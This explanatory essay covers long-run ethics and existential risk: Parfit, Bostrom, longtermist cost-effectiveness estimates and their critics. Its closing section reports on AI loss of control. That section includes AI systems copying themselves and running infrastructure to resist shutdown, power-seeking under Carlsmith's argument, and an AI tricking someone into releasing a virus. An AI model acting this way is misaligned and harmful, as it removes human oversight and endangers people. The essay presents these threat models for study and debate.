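# Long-run reasoning about permanent and multigenerational risks from transformative technologies

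## What are permanent and multigenerational risks?

Permanent and multigenerational risks are risks of harm that would outlast the people alive when it began. Modern discussion of them owes a great deal to a page near the end of the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before it, and he asked whether the greater difference lies between peace and the war with survivors, or between that war and extinction. He thought most people would choose the first difference, but he believed the second is very much greater.

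Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths, but Parfit was also counting the future that extinction would prevent. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. If that possible history were compressed into a single day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second (about 0.9 seconds for ten thousand years out of a billion). If one person in a hundred survives, their descendants may still live through the rest of that history.

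This reasoning assumes that the survivors would recover, which Parfit did not argue for. Eighty million people scattered over a ruined planet might rebuild within a few centuries. If they never did, the war would be nearly as bad as extinction, not far less bad as Parfit claimed. Later writers' definitions depend on whether humanity recovers.

Parfit expected two otherwise very different groups to agree with this claim. Classical utilitarians, who judge acts by the total happiness they produce, would point to the vast amount of happiness that extinction would prevent. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what Parfit, borrowing an older phrase, called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. They would say that the highest achievements in these areas are still to come. The claim therefore does not depend on a single moral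 theory, but both groups count good things that would happen to people who do not yet exist, which not everyone accepts.

### Sorting risks by scope and severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), which gives six categories. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm destroys its victims or cripples them for good. Death and a lifetime prison sentence are terminal for one person, and genocide is terminal for a people. Bostrom calls risks that are both global and terminal "existential risks". These are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

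Many catastrophes do not count as permanent risks. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that such events could still be terminal for persecuted groups.

The six boxes have no separate category for a harm that lasts three hundred years and then ends. Bostrom tentatively put a temporary worldwide dark age in the same global and endurable box as an economic recession. Eleven years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added two levels of scope to the grid, based on how many generations a harm affects. It also renamed the worst level of severity "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and added a level for harms too slight to notice. The table omits those slight harms and takes its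 examples from both papers.

| Scope | Who suffers the harm | Endurable example | Crushing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | One person | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A region or a distinct group | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | All or most people now alive | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Humanity for numerous generations | A dark age | Ageing |
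| Pan-generational | All or almost all future generations | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

The row and column together explain why ageing, which looks odd beside the other entries, is in the table. It kills people in every generation, and medicine might one day end it.

The trans-generational row contains *multigenerational risk*, a risk of harm that lasts for several generations but may end. Nuclear waste is the standard example. It stays dangerous for far longer than any government that buries it can expect to exist, but the danger fades and a society that suffers a leak can recover. In his essay *The Further Future*, Parfit imagines a similar case, in which a community chooses between two energy policies that are both completely safe for at least two centuries. The Risky Policy gives a somewhat higher standard of living during that time but carries dangers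 afterwards. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. Parfit argues that the community is not excused because the victims did not exist when it chose, just as a man who leaves a trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old child ten years later.

A *permanent risk* is a risk of harm from which nobody can ever expect a recovery. Extinction is the clearest example. Every existential risk is permanent, but some permanent losses are not existential. When the last copy of an ancient literature burns, no later generation can recover it, but humanity goes on. A loss of freedom may or may not be existential. A dictatorship that collapses after two hundred years has done multigenerational harm, while one that ruled the whole world and could never fall would be an existential catastrophe, even with everybody still alive. People living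 in the first century of such a regime might have no way to tell whether it would ever end.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom included catastrophes that leave survivors. He distinguished four ways humanity could lose its future, defined in relation to what he called technological maturity, a state in which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Humanity could die out before reaching that state. It could survive but never get there, for example because it never recovers from a collapse. It could get there in a dismal and irreparable condition, or get there with good prospects and then permanently ruin them. By "humanity" he meant intelligent life that originates on Earth, so having descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens* would not in itself be a catastrophe.

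This list rests on a view of human potential that not everyone will share. It includes "plateauing" as a form of permanent stagnation, so a decent and peaceful civilization that merely stopped advancing would count as an existential catastrophe. A reader who sees nothing terrible in such a world can still accept the category of existential catastrophe and dispute what belongs in it. There is much less room to dispute that extinction and a permanent world tyranny belong.

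In these definitions, "risk" refers to what people can reasonably believe on the evidence they have. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. In 2002, Bostrom nonetheless counted the test as the first human-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide whether to go ahead could not yet rule out the disaster.

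### Technology, lasting states and how to weigh them

The first such risk came from a weapons laboratory, which fits a wider pattern. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is a fair reason to think that they will not wipe it out in the next hundred. It has no such record with new or future inventions. Bostrom concluded that human activity accounts for the great majority of existential risk in the foreseeable future, and that most of the biggest risks seem tied to technological breakthroughs still to come. A *transformative technology* is one that can change the condition of humanity as a whole. Nuclear weapons are an existing example, and advanced AI and engineered biology are the usual candidates for the next.

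A transformative technology matters for the very long run if it can push the world into a *persistent state*, a condition that tends to last for a very long time once entered. Extinction is one, since nobody is left to reverse it. A world government able to detect all opposition and choose its own successors might be another. Writers use the term *lock-in* for the persistence of values, institutions or a distribution of power that later generations cannot easily change.

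Nobody knows in advance whether a given technology will lead to a persistent state, so any comparison of precautions must combine how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The usual tool is *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A measure with one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of a thousand lives saved. When the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous, it is hard to say whether such a gamble should be treated as equal to a certain outcome with the same expected value.

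Such a sum includes two kinds of value. Something has *intrinsic value* if it is good in itself and *instrumental value* if it is good for what it leads to. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) reserved the name "Ultimate Good" for what is desirable in itself and not as a means. In long-run reasoning, the intrinsic value lies in the lives that people will lead in the future, and perhaps in what they will discover and make. Lowering the risk of catastrophe has instrumental value because it protects that future, so it is worth only as much as the future is, and protecting a miserable future would do no good. Sidgwick saw that he had to assume that human life on average holds more pleasure than pain, and he admitted that "thoughtful persons" had denied it. Bostrom likewise states as a premise that lives usually have significant positive value, and his definition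 of an existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad on the whole.

The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a person or government reduces the weight given to a cost or benefit the later it occurs. At 0.7 per cent a year, the weight halves each century, so 1,000 deaths a century from now count as 500 deaths today, and 1,000 deaths two centuries from now count as 250.

### A short history

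The dispute over whether future well-being should count for less predates nuclear weapons. Sidgwick held that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of that person's happiness "from a universal point of view", except that we know less about how our acts will affect posterity, or whether there will be any posterity to affect. He also wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He was discussing celibacy, but Parfit later paraphrased the remark as being about the destruction of mankind. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that later enjoyments count in full, and called discounting them "ethically indefensible", a product of weak imagination. In his example, a family with £500 a year should save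 about £300, and he conceded that his rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Later in the article, he also worked out what happens if one does discount.

Sidgwick and Ramsey asked how to treat posterity, but largely assumed there would be one. Parfit questioned that assumption by comparing two wars, and Bostrom (2002, 2013) named and classified the danger. In his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) argued more broadly that what matters most is to do what is best, in expectation, for the general path along which our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Preventing extinction is one way to affect that path. Beckstead's claim covered only good and bad consequences for the world, not other moral considerations.

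Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to general readers. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill aimed to make the argument more rigorous and to show that it follows from a much wider range of moral and empirical views than Bostrom or Beckstead had relied on. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Strong longtermism* holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls longtermism "a radical departure from conventional thinking" about how to make the world better. Longtermism's impartiality between generations dates back at least to Sidgwick. Its more recent and more contested claim is that people alive now can improve the far future enough that doing so should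 set their priorities.

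## How does valuing the far future lead to reducing permanent risks?

The contested claim that people alive now can do enough for the far future to let it set their priorities rests on a short argument:

1. People who will live in the far future matter morally.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. Some choices open to people today affect which persistent state the world enters.
4. Lowering a permanent risk is one such choice.
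5. Lowering permanent risks therefore has very great instrumental value.

The argument depends on the moral premise that future people matter. It also depends on empirical questions that nobody can settle by experiment, such as how many future people there will be, whether present choices have lasting effects, and whether money or effort can lower a given risk. Finally, it assumes that future lives would be good on the whole, that their absence would be a loss, and that expected value is the right way to weigh a small chance of an enormous benefit.

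Most decisions have no foreseeable effects after a few centuries. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill discuss a "washing-out hypothesis", on which the expected effects of a choice fade so quickly that the near-term effects matter most. They think this is true of only some decisions. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) illustrates why with the example of a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. The ball keeps moving until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is such a hole, so reducing the risk of it can have an effect that does not fade. Survival is less persistent, because a ball that misses one hole may roll into the next. The value of steering the ball away from one hole therefore also depends on how many others lie ahead.

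### Greaves and MacAskill's thesis

Greaves and MacAskill turn this outline into a claim precise enough to test. By "the far future" they mean everything after a date surprisingly distant from the decision, say 100 years. Their main thesis is *axiological strong longtermism*, where "axiological" means that it concerns the value of our options and not yet our duties. It has two clauses, both about the most important decisions that people face today:

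- Any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Any option close to the best overall does much more good after the 100-year mark than before it.

If both hold, a donor can find the best options by looking only at far-future effects, and most of the good those options do will come after the donor's death.

In this thesis, "good" means the benefit a person can expect on the evidence available when deciding, compared with wasting the money. Greaves and MacAskill claim that far-future benefits are many times larger than near-future ones, but not that near-future benefits are small. The thesis concerns how a society spends money when any cause is open to it, where an individual gives, and which career a person chooses.

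They derive the thesis from a simpler condition, the *benefit ratio*. It holds when the most good anyone can do for the far future, without harming the near future on balance, is many times the most good anyone can do for the near future. Suppose the two figures are 100 units and 10 units. The best option overall must then be worth at least 100, so any option within 10 per cent of the best is worth at least 90. No more than 10 of those 90 units can come from the near future. At least 80 come from the far future, eight times as much. In general, if the ratio is *n* and an option falls short of the best by at most a fraction ε, its far-future benefit is at least (1 − ε)*n* − 1 times its near-future benefit. (For the clause about being near-best for the far future, the proof also sets aside options that do net harm in the near future.)

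The proof is simple, so the dispute is over whether the benefit ratio holds in the real world. To estimate the near-future benefit, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell. More speculative projects might do better, but Greaves and MacAskill note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had looked hard for human-centred options with more short-term impact and struggled to find them. They leave out animal welfare and count only bednets' near-term effects.

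### The number of future lives

The estimate for the far future starts with how long humanity might last. *Homo sapiens* has survived for over 200,000 years, which suggests an expected future of at least 87,000 years if only natural dangers threaten us. Comparison with other mammal species suggests about a million years, and the Earth should remain habitable for about a billion. The table gives the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill take from a technical report by Toby Newberry, with durations converted from centuries to years. "Digital life" means conscious beings that run on computers, which may or may not be possible.

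| Scenario | Duration in years | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital life | 1 million | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 1 billion | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10 trillion | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

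The smallest number here, 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion), is more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today. The largest is 10³¹ times the smallest.

The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of future lives, because the scenarios differ in size far more than most people's probabilities for them do. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the total, while near-certainty of a million years on Earth adds 10¹⁴. For the two to contribute equally, the chance of the Milky Way future would have to be one in 10²². Even a 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the total.

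Greaves and MacAskill think it would be overconfident to rule out the large scenarios. They compare how surprised we would be to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems with how surprised we would be to win a lottery. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of settling the Milky Way, roughly the odds of a lottery jackpot, would add 10²⁸ expected lives. But the table multiplies durations by carrying capacities, the numbers of lives each setting could support, and people might not fill the space available. Greaves and MacAskill themselves note that richer societies tend to have fewer children and that the human population might shrink indefinitely after 2100.

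They believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. They also sympathise with readers who do not want the whole case to depend on tiny chances of galactic settlement, so they repeat every calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. Greaves and colleagues also reach 10¹⁴, by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the full billion years with ten billion people in each century.

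### The break-even sum

These figures let us calculate how much a precaution must reduce the risk of extinction to do as much good as bednets. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion of bednets saves 250,000 lives. If 10¹⁴ people will live provided that humanity avoids extinction, the same money does as much good if it lowers the risk of extinction by 250,000 divided by 10¹⁴, or 2.5 in a billion. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the break-even reduction falls to 2.5 in ten trillion. If humanity would last only 87,000 years even with the precaution, with ten billion people a century, it rises to about 29 in a billion.

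This calculation counts a future person's existence as equal in value to saving someone already alive, which many population ethicists reject. It assumes that if humanity survives this danger, it will have its full expected future. It also relies on expected value even when the probability is a few parts in a billion. Each of these assumptions is open to serious challenge, but the calculation still gives a definite threshold to compare actual proposals against.

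Greaves and MacAskill estimate the effects of several precautions. The risk-reduction column shows their figures converted to a common rate per $1 billion, and the other columns show their own results.

| Use of the money | Cut in risk per $1 billion | Lives per $100, if 10¹⁴ to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | None counted | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 5 in a billion | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
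| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.003 in a billion | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 1.8 in a billion | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 10,000 in a billion | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the two larger estimates of the future, every precaution beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, work on AI is the only option still open that beats them.

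The asteroid figures have the firmest basis. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked over 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. The remaining chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the rest might cost up to $1.2 billion. However, Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth.

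The results depend heavily on such assumptions. In the same year, Greaves and colleagues used Matheny's older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that comes to $400 per life saved, a tenth of the cost with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for detection, with the same number of future lives, imply more than $3 million per life. The projects differ, but most of the gap, a factor of several thousand, comes from different views of how likely an extinction-level impact is, even though asteroids are the danger that scientists can measure best.

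**Pandemics.** In a 2017 paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century, with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the method with the highest result, which its own developers considered flawed, and average the others to get about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by 1 per cent. With 10¹⁴ future lives, this spending does slightly less good per dollar than bednets, but the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty. At the lowest published risk estimate, the spending would fall short of bednets by a factor of nearly 40. However, the $250 billion is an upper-end cost for a broad programme that wasn't designed to prevent extinction, and more targeted work might achieve more per dollar.

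Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They cite expert judgements that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 per cent, including a survey of 352 researchers with a median answer of 5 per cent. They assume only a 0.1 per cent chance over the coming century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in at least 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The survey offers some support for the size of the risk, but no comparable evidence supports the estimate of what the money would achieve.

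On the restricted estimate, the case therefore depends on AI safety, the precaution with the weakest evidence. The margin is wide. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, spending $1 billion on safety would match bednets by removing one 400,000th of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that bednets would win if the risk were 0.001 per cent and the money removed only 0.001 per cent of it. They call that combination unreasonable, but acknowledge that the point is contentious. Someone who thinks that safety research is as likely to speed up dangerous systems as to make them safe would reject the estimate however large the danger, because the expected reduction in risk would be zero.

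Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure about all these precautions could respond by funding research into which ones work, or by investing money for later use. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, and after two centuries the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. A critic who claims that the far future is beyond our influence would need to argue that no useful option exists now and that research will almost certainly never find one, which would be hard to do. But money saved for a future emergency can't help against a catastrophe that comes before anyone spends it.

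The same arithmetic gives much less weight to multigenerational risks. At ten billion people a century, a dark age lasting three centuries would affect about 30 billion people, compared with a hundred trillion for extinction. Even if it were as bad for each of them as losing their life, $1 billion would have to lower its probability by about eight in a million to do as much good as the same money spent on bednets. That is more than 3,000 times the reduction needed for extinction. Preventing such a dark age may still be well worth the money, but the size of the far future adds little to the case for doing so unless the dark age might become permanent.

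### A key priority or the top priority?

The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak one is longtermism itself, which MacAskill described in an interview in Publishers Weekly, *Future People Count* (2022), as the view that the far future is a key priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics, uses almost the same definition. A government can have several key priorities, so the weak conclusion does not require showing that the far future outranks malaria or poverty. A pandemic programme that did 80 per cent as much good per dollar as bednets would be a very good use of money. The weak conclusion holds even if many of the numbers above are too high.

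Strong longtermism holds only if the comparison favours the far future by a wide margin. With 10²⁴ future lives, it does on every estimate in the table, but with 10¹⁴ the result depends on the estimate for AI, and so on a judgement about what safety spending achieves. The comparison also reflects conditions in 2021, when Greaves and MacAskill knew of only one major foundation that focused on the safety of superintelligent AI, and it was spending under $30 million a year. They say this neglect is crucial to their argument, and they are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if 10 per cent of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

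In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) say that even if every premise of the standard argument is correct, it supports only "minimal longtermism", the view that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. "Expansive longtermism" holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that far-future effects settle the value of nearly every decision, and that both claims would remain true even if more than half of world output went to long-term projects. On the expansive view, even the choice of breakfast matters for the long run, because a cheaper one leaves more to save and a healthier one makes a person more productive. Greaves and Tarsney find the arguments for such claims suggestive but inconclusive, and much more speculative than the case for minimal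 longtermism.

A simple model of diminishing returns shows how much is at stake. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year, or 0.001 per cent of its output, on reducing existential risk, and each doubling of that spending halves the value of the next dollar. Private consumption follows the same rule, so an extra dollar is worth most to people in extreme poverty, who live on about $500 a year. If the next dollar spent on reducing risk does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone that poor, the ideal budget for risk reduction is about 0.25 per cent of world output. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal budget is about 71 per cent, which would leave each person about $3,570 a year to live on.

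Greaves and Tarsney report that longtermists hold views at both ends of this range, and find reasonable grounds for either. The model is only an illustration, but it shows how much the size of the advantage matters. An advisory body would ask for a new budget line if it accepted the tenfold figure, but for major changes to the economy if it accepted the larger one.

### From value to duty

Even a large difference in value does not by itself create a duty. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Even if her joy would outweigh the nuisance of wet clothes, so that wading in would have the best results, the passer-by may reasonably decline. If the child is drowning, the passer-by must wade in, because her life is at stake and the passer-by still only gets wet. Greaves and colleagues argue that choosing between causes is more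 like the drowning case.

This is the *stakes-sensitivity argument*. Thornley's *Summary*, a short account of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, states the argument's main premise that we should take one of the best actions when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and the action breaks no serious moral constraint. Giving to pandemic prevention instead of another charity appears to meet all three conditions. Together with axiological strong longtermism, the premise implies *deontic strong longtermism*, a claim about what we ought to do.

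The constraints limit what the argument can justify. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their view would excuse the guillotine if the French Revolution had good results in the long run. They think it would not, because serious constraints may hold whatever the stakes, and because there is almost always another way to get nearly the same benefit. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

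In *Staking Our Future*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects the idea that high stakes generally override other moral considerations. He uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many people think we should rescue Jones however large the audience is. Yet if small pleasures add up, a large enough audience makes it better overall to let the match finish. In this case, the value at stake can grow without limit and still create no duty to choose the better outcome.

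Mogensen does not think this example settles the matter for longtermism, because the benefits at stake there are not trivial. He says nobody should save one patient for certain instead of vaccinating a whole population when the vaccine would save millions. His main objection concerns choices that determine who will exist. A woman he calls Hiroko can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different child who can see. Assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, Mogensen accepts that waiting would be better, but he denies that she is obliged to wait, since the blind child could not exist otherwise. He argues that repeating the choice can make the difference in value as large as we like without creating an obligation. Policies that shape the far future also change who will live in it, so Mogensen concludes that we may have a reason, but no duty, to bring about a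 better far future.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same argument would apply to climate change. Nearly all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If effects of this kind could never create a duty, concern for those people's welfare would give governments no obligation to cut emissions, which Greaves and MacAskill think is clearly wrong. This is a reason to reject Mogensen's position, but it does not identify a flaw in his reasoning about Hiroko. His view also allows that reducing permanent risks is admirable and worth encouraging even where it is not obligatory.

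Another objection is that the argument asks too much of the living. If the ideal budget is 71 per cent of world output, a duty to do what is best would leave people today with very little. Greaves and Tarsney describe such a world, in which most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counter-terrorism, farmers grow just enough rice and beans to feed them, and hardly any money goes to healthcare or the arts. They think this is somewhat less likely to be the ideal than a world that spends modestly on direct precautions and otherwise reduces risk through good government, education and prosperity, all of which people now alive would want anyway. They also doubt that the bleak world could last, because burnout and backlash would set in.

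Greaves and MacAskill's main answer is that the objection counts against a rule of always doing what is best, not against the claim about what is best. People who refuse to give 99 per cent of their income to the world's poorest do not usually conclude that poverty is morally irrelevant. They give something, perhaps a fair share. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if there is a limit to what morality can demand, rich societies are far below it. Raising spending on existential risk from 0.001 to 0.25 per cent of world output would multiply it by 250 and cost someone on an average income one day's earnings a year. This is a convincing defence of doing much more than at present, but a weaker defence of deontic strong longtermism. Once there is a limit on sacrifice, the far future may guide how people spend their charitable money without determining how much they must give.

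Redirecting money to these risks can also harm people other than the donors. If a foundation moves $1 billion from bednets to AI safety, its staff give up nothing, but about 250,000 people whom the bednets would have saved may die. Greaves and MacAskill defend the step from what is best to what we have a duty to do by pointing to soldiers, voters and protesters, who accept burdens for the sake of tiny chances of helping any particular person. They concede in a note that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. The objection is much weaker if the money comes from luxuries instead of bednets, and since the world spends only 0.001 per cent of its output on these risks, there is plenty of other spending to draw on.

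## How could new technologies cause harm that lasts for generations or for ever?

The case for spending on permanent risks depends on there being permanent risks that people can reduce, and few of these are natural. Humanity could expect to survive at least another 87,000 years if only natural dangers threatened it, according to an estimate based on *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). They started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and asked how high the yearly risk of extinction could have been.

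### What the age of our species shows

Suppose every year carries the same small risk of extinction, μ. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then e^(−μt). If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, as ours has. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have one chance in ten. These figures measure how surprising our survival would be at each level of risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. At a constant 1 in 87,000, extinction would come after 87,000 years on average, or later if the risk were lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

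This reasoning could mislead us, because only a species that has survived for a long time can date its own fossils, and perhaps we are the lucky survivors of a very dangerous world. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step to their model, such as language or science, that a species must take before it can study its own past. If that step can sometimes come early, observers in a dangerous world will tend to have short histories. Where species typically die out within 1,000 years, those that reach science do so unusually fast and look back on about 1,000 years, not 200,000. In the simplest version of the model, the correction never shifts the limits by more than a factor of two. The limits fail only if science needs a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa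 as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

The inference applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over that whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same formula, if the yearly risk of extinction were about 1 in 35, humanity would still have one chance in ten of surviving 81 years, but would probably be destroyed within a century. Our record with nuclear weapons is therefore far too short to show that they are safe, and we have no record with AI systems more capable than people.

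The little evidence on human-made dangers suggests higher risks. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On that assumption, the extinction risk that year was about 1 in 3,000 even at Kennedy's lower odds, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a supposition, but the risk would still exceed that limit unless the figure were more than four times too high.

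### Engineered pathogens and nuclear war

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. To cause extinction, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in. Any survivors would have to be unable to support themselves or have children, and humanity's efforts to understand the threat and respond would have to fail. A disease that killed 99.9 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would still leave 8.3 million. The last survivors would also be the hardest to infect, because they would be scattered and have strong reasons to avoid each other.

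Modern travel spreads natural diseases to places they would never have reached before, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to increase the natural danger at least 14-fold for it to reach 1 in 1,000 a year. Engineering could also produce a pathogen that natural selection would not. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and the risk from natural ones at 1 in 10,000.

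Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that an AI system much smarter than today's could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that such a weapon would be easy to build. He said the work depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that if this were simple, drug design would be very easy. Xing's objection is a good reason to expect any one attempt to fail, but it is less reassuring over a century in which the tools improve and many people can try.

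Nuclear war would threaten people far from the targets mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. The smoke would eventually clear, so the harm would be permanent only if no group large enough to reproduce survived, or if the survivors never rebuilt. Some evidence about survival comes from the most severe volcanic eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out our ancestors, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Those people lived by foraging, however, and it is hard to know how a population that depends on farms and trade would cope. Parfit assumed that survivors would recover, but there has never been a worldwide collapse against which to test this.

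### Loss of control over advanced AI

Unlike a pathogen, an AI system might adapt its plans to the people fighting it. Most failures of AI are reversible because people can switch the system off, retrain it or repair the damage. Loss of control would be permanent if AI systems could prevent all of this, for instance by copying themselves widely and running the infrastructure that people depend on. Humanity could survive and still permanently lose control over its future. This could also begin without an attack. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing over more and more power as AI automates the economy.

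The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the best-known argument that this could happen. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. People will become able to build, at an affordable price, AI systems that are powerful and can pursue goals.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building *aligned* systems, whose goals match what people want, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
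4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith treats each of his six premises as conditional on the ones before it, so anyone who accepts his framework can multiply the premises' probabilities to get the probability of the conclusion. Modest differences in judgement about each premise therefore produce a large difference in the result. If every premise has a probability of 80 per cent, the conclusion's probability is 26 per cent, but if every premise has a probability of 50 per cent, it is 1.6 per cent.

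The third and fourth premises usually rest on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as power and resources, help with almost any goal. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to make money would both do better with more computers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this idea cannot support the conclusion. He separates three claims:

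- **Goal realization.** Power would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for AI takeover depends on the claim that AI systems would pursue power even if that meant disempowering humanity, but the usual reasoning shows only that power would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

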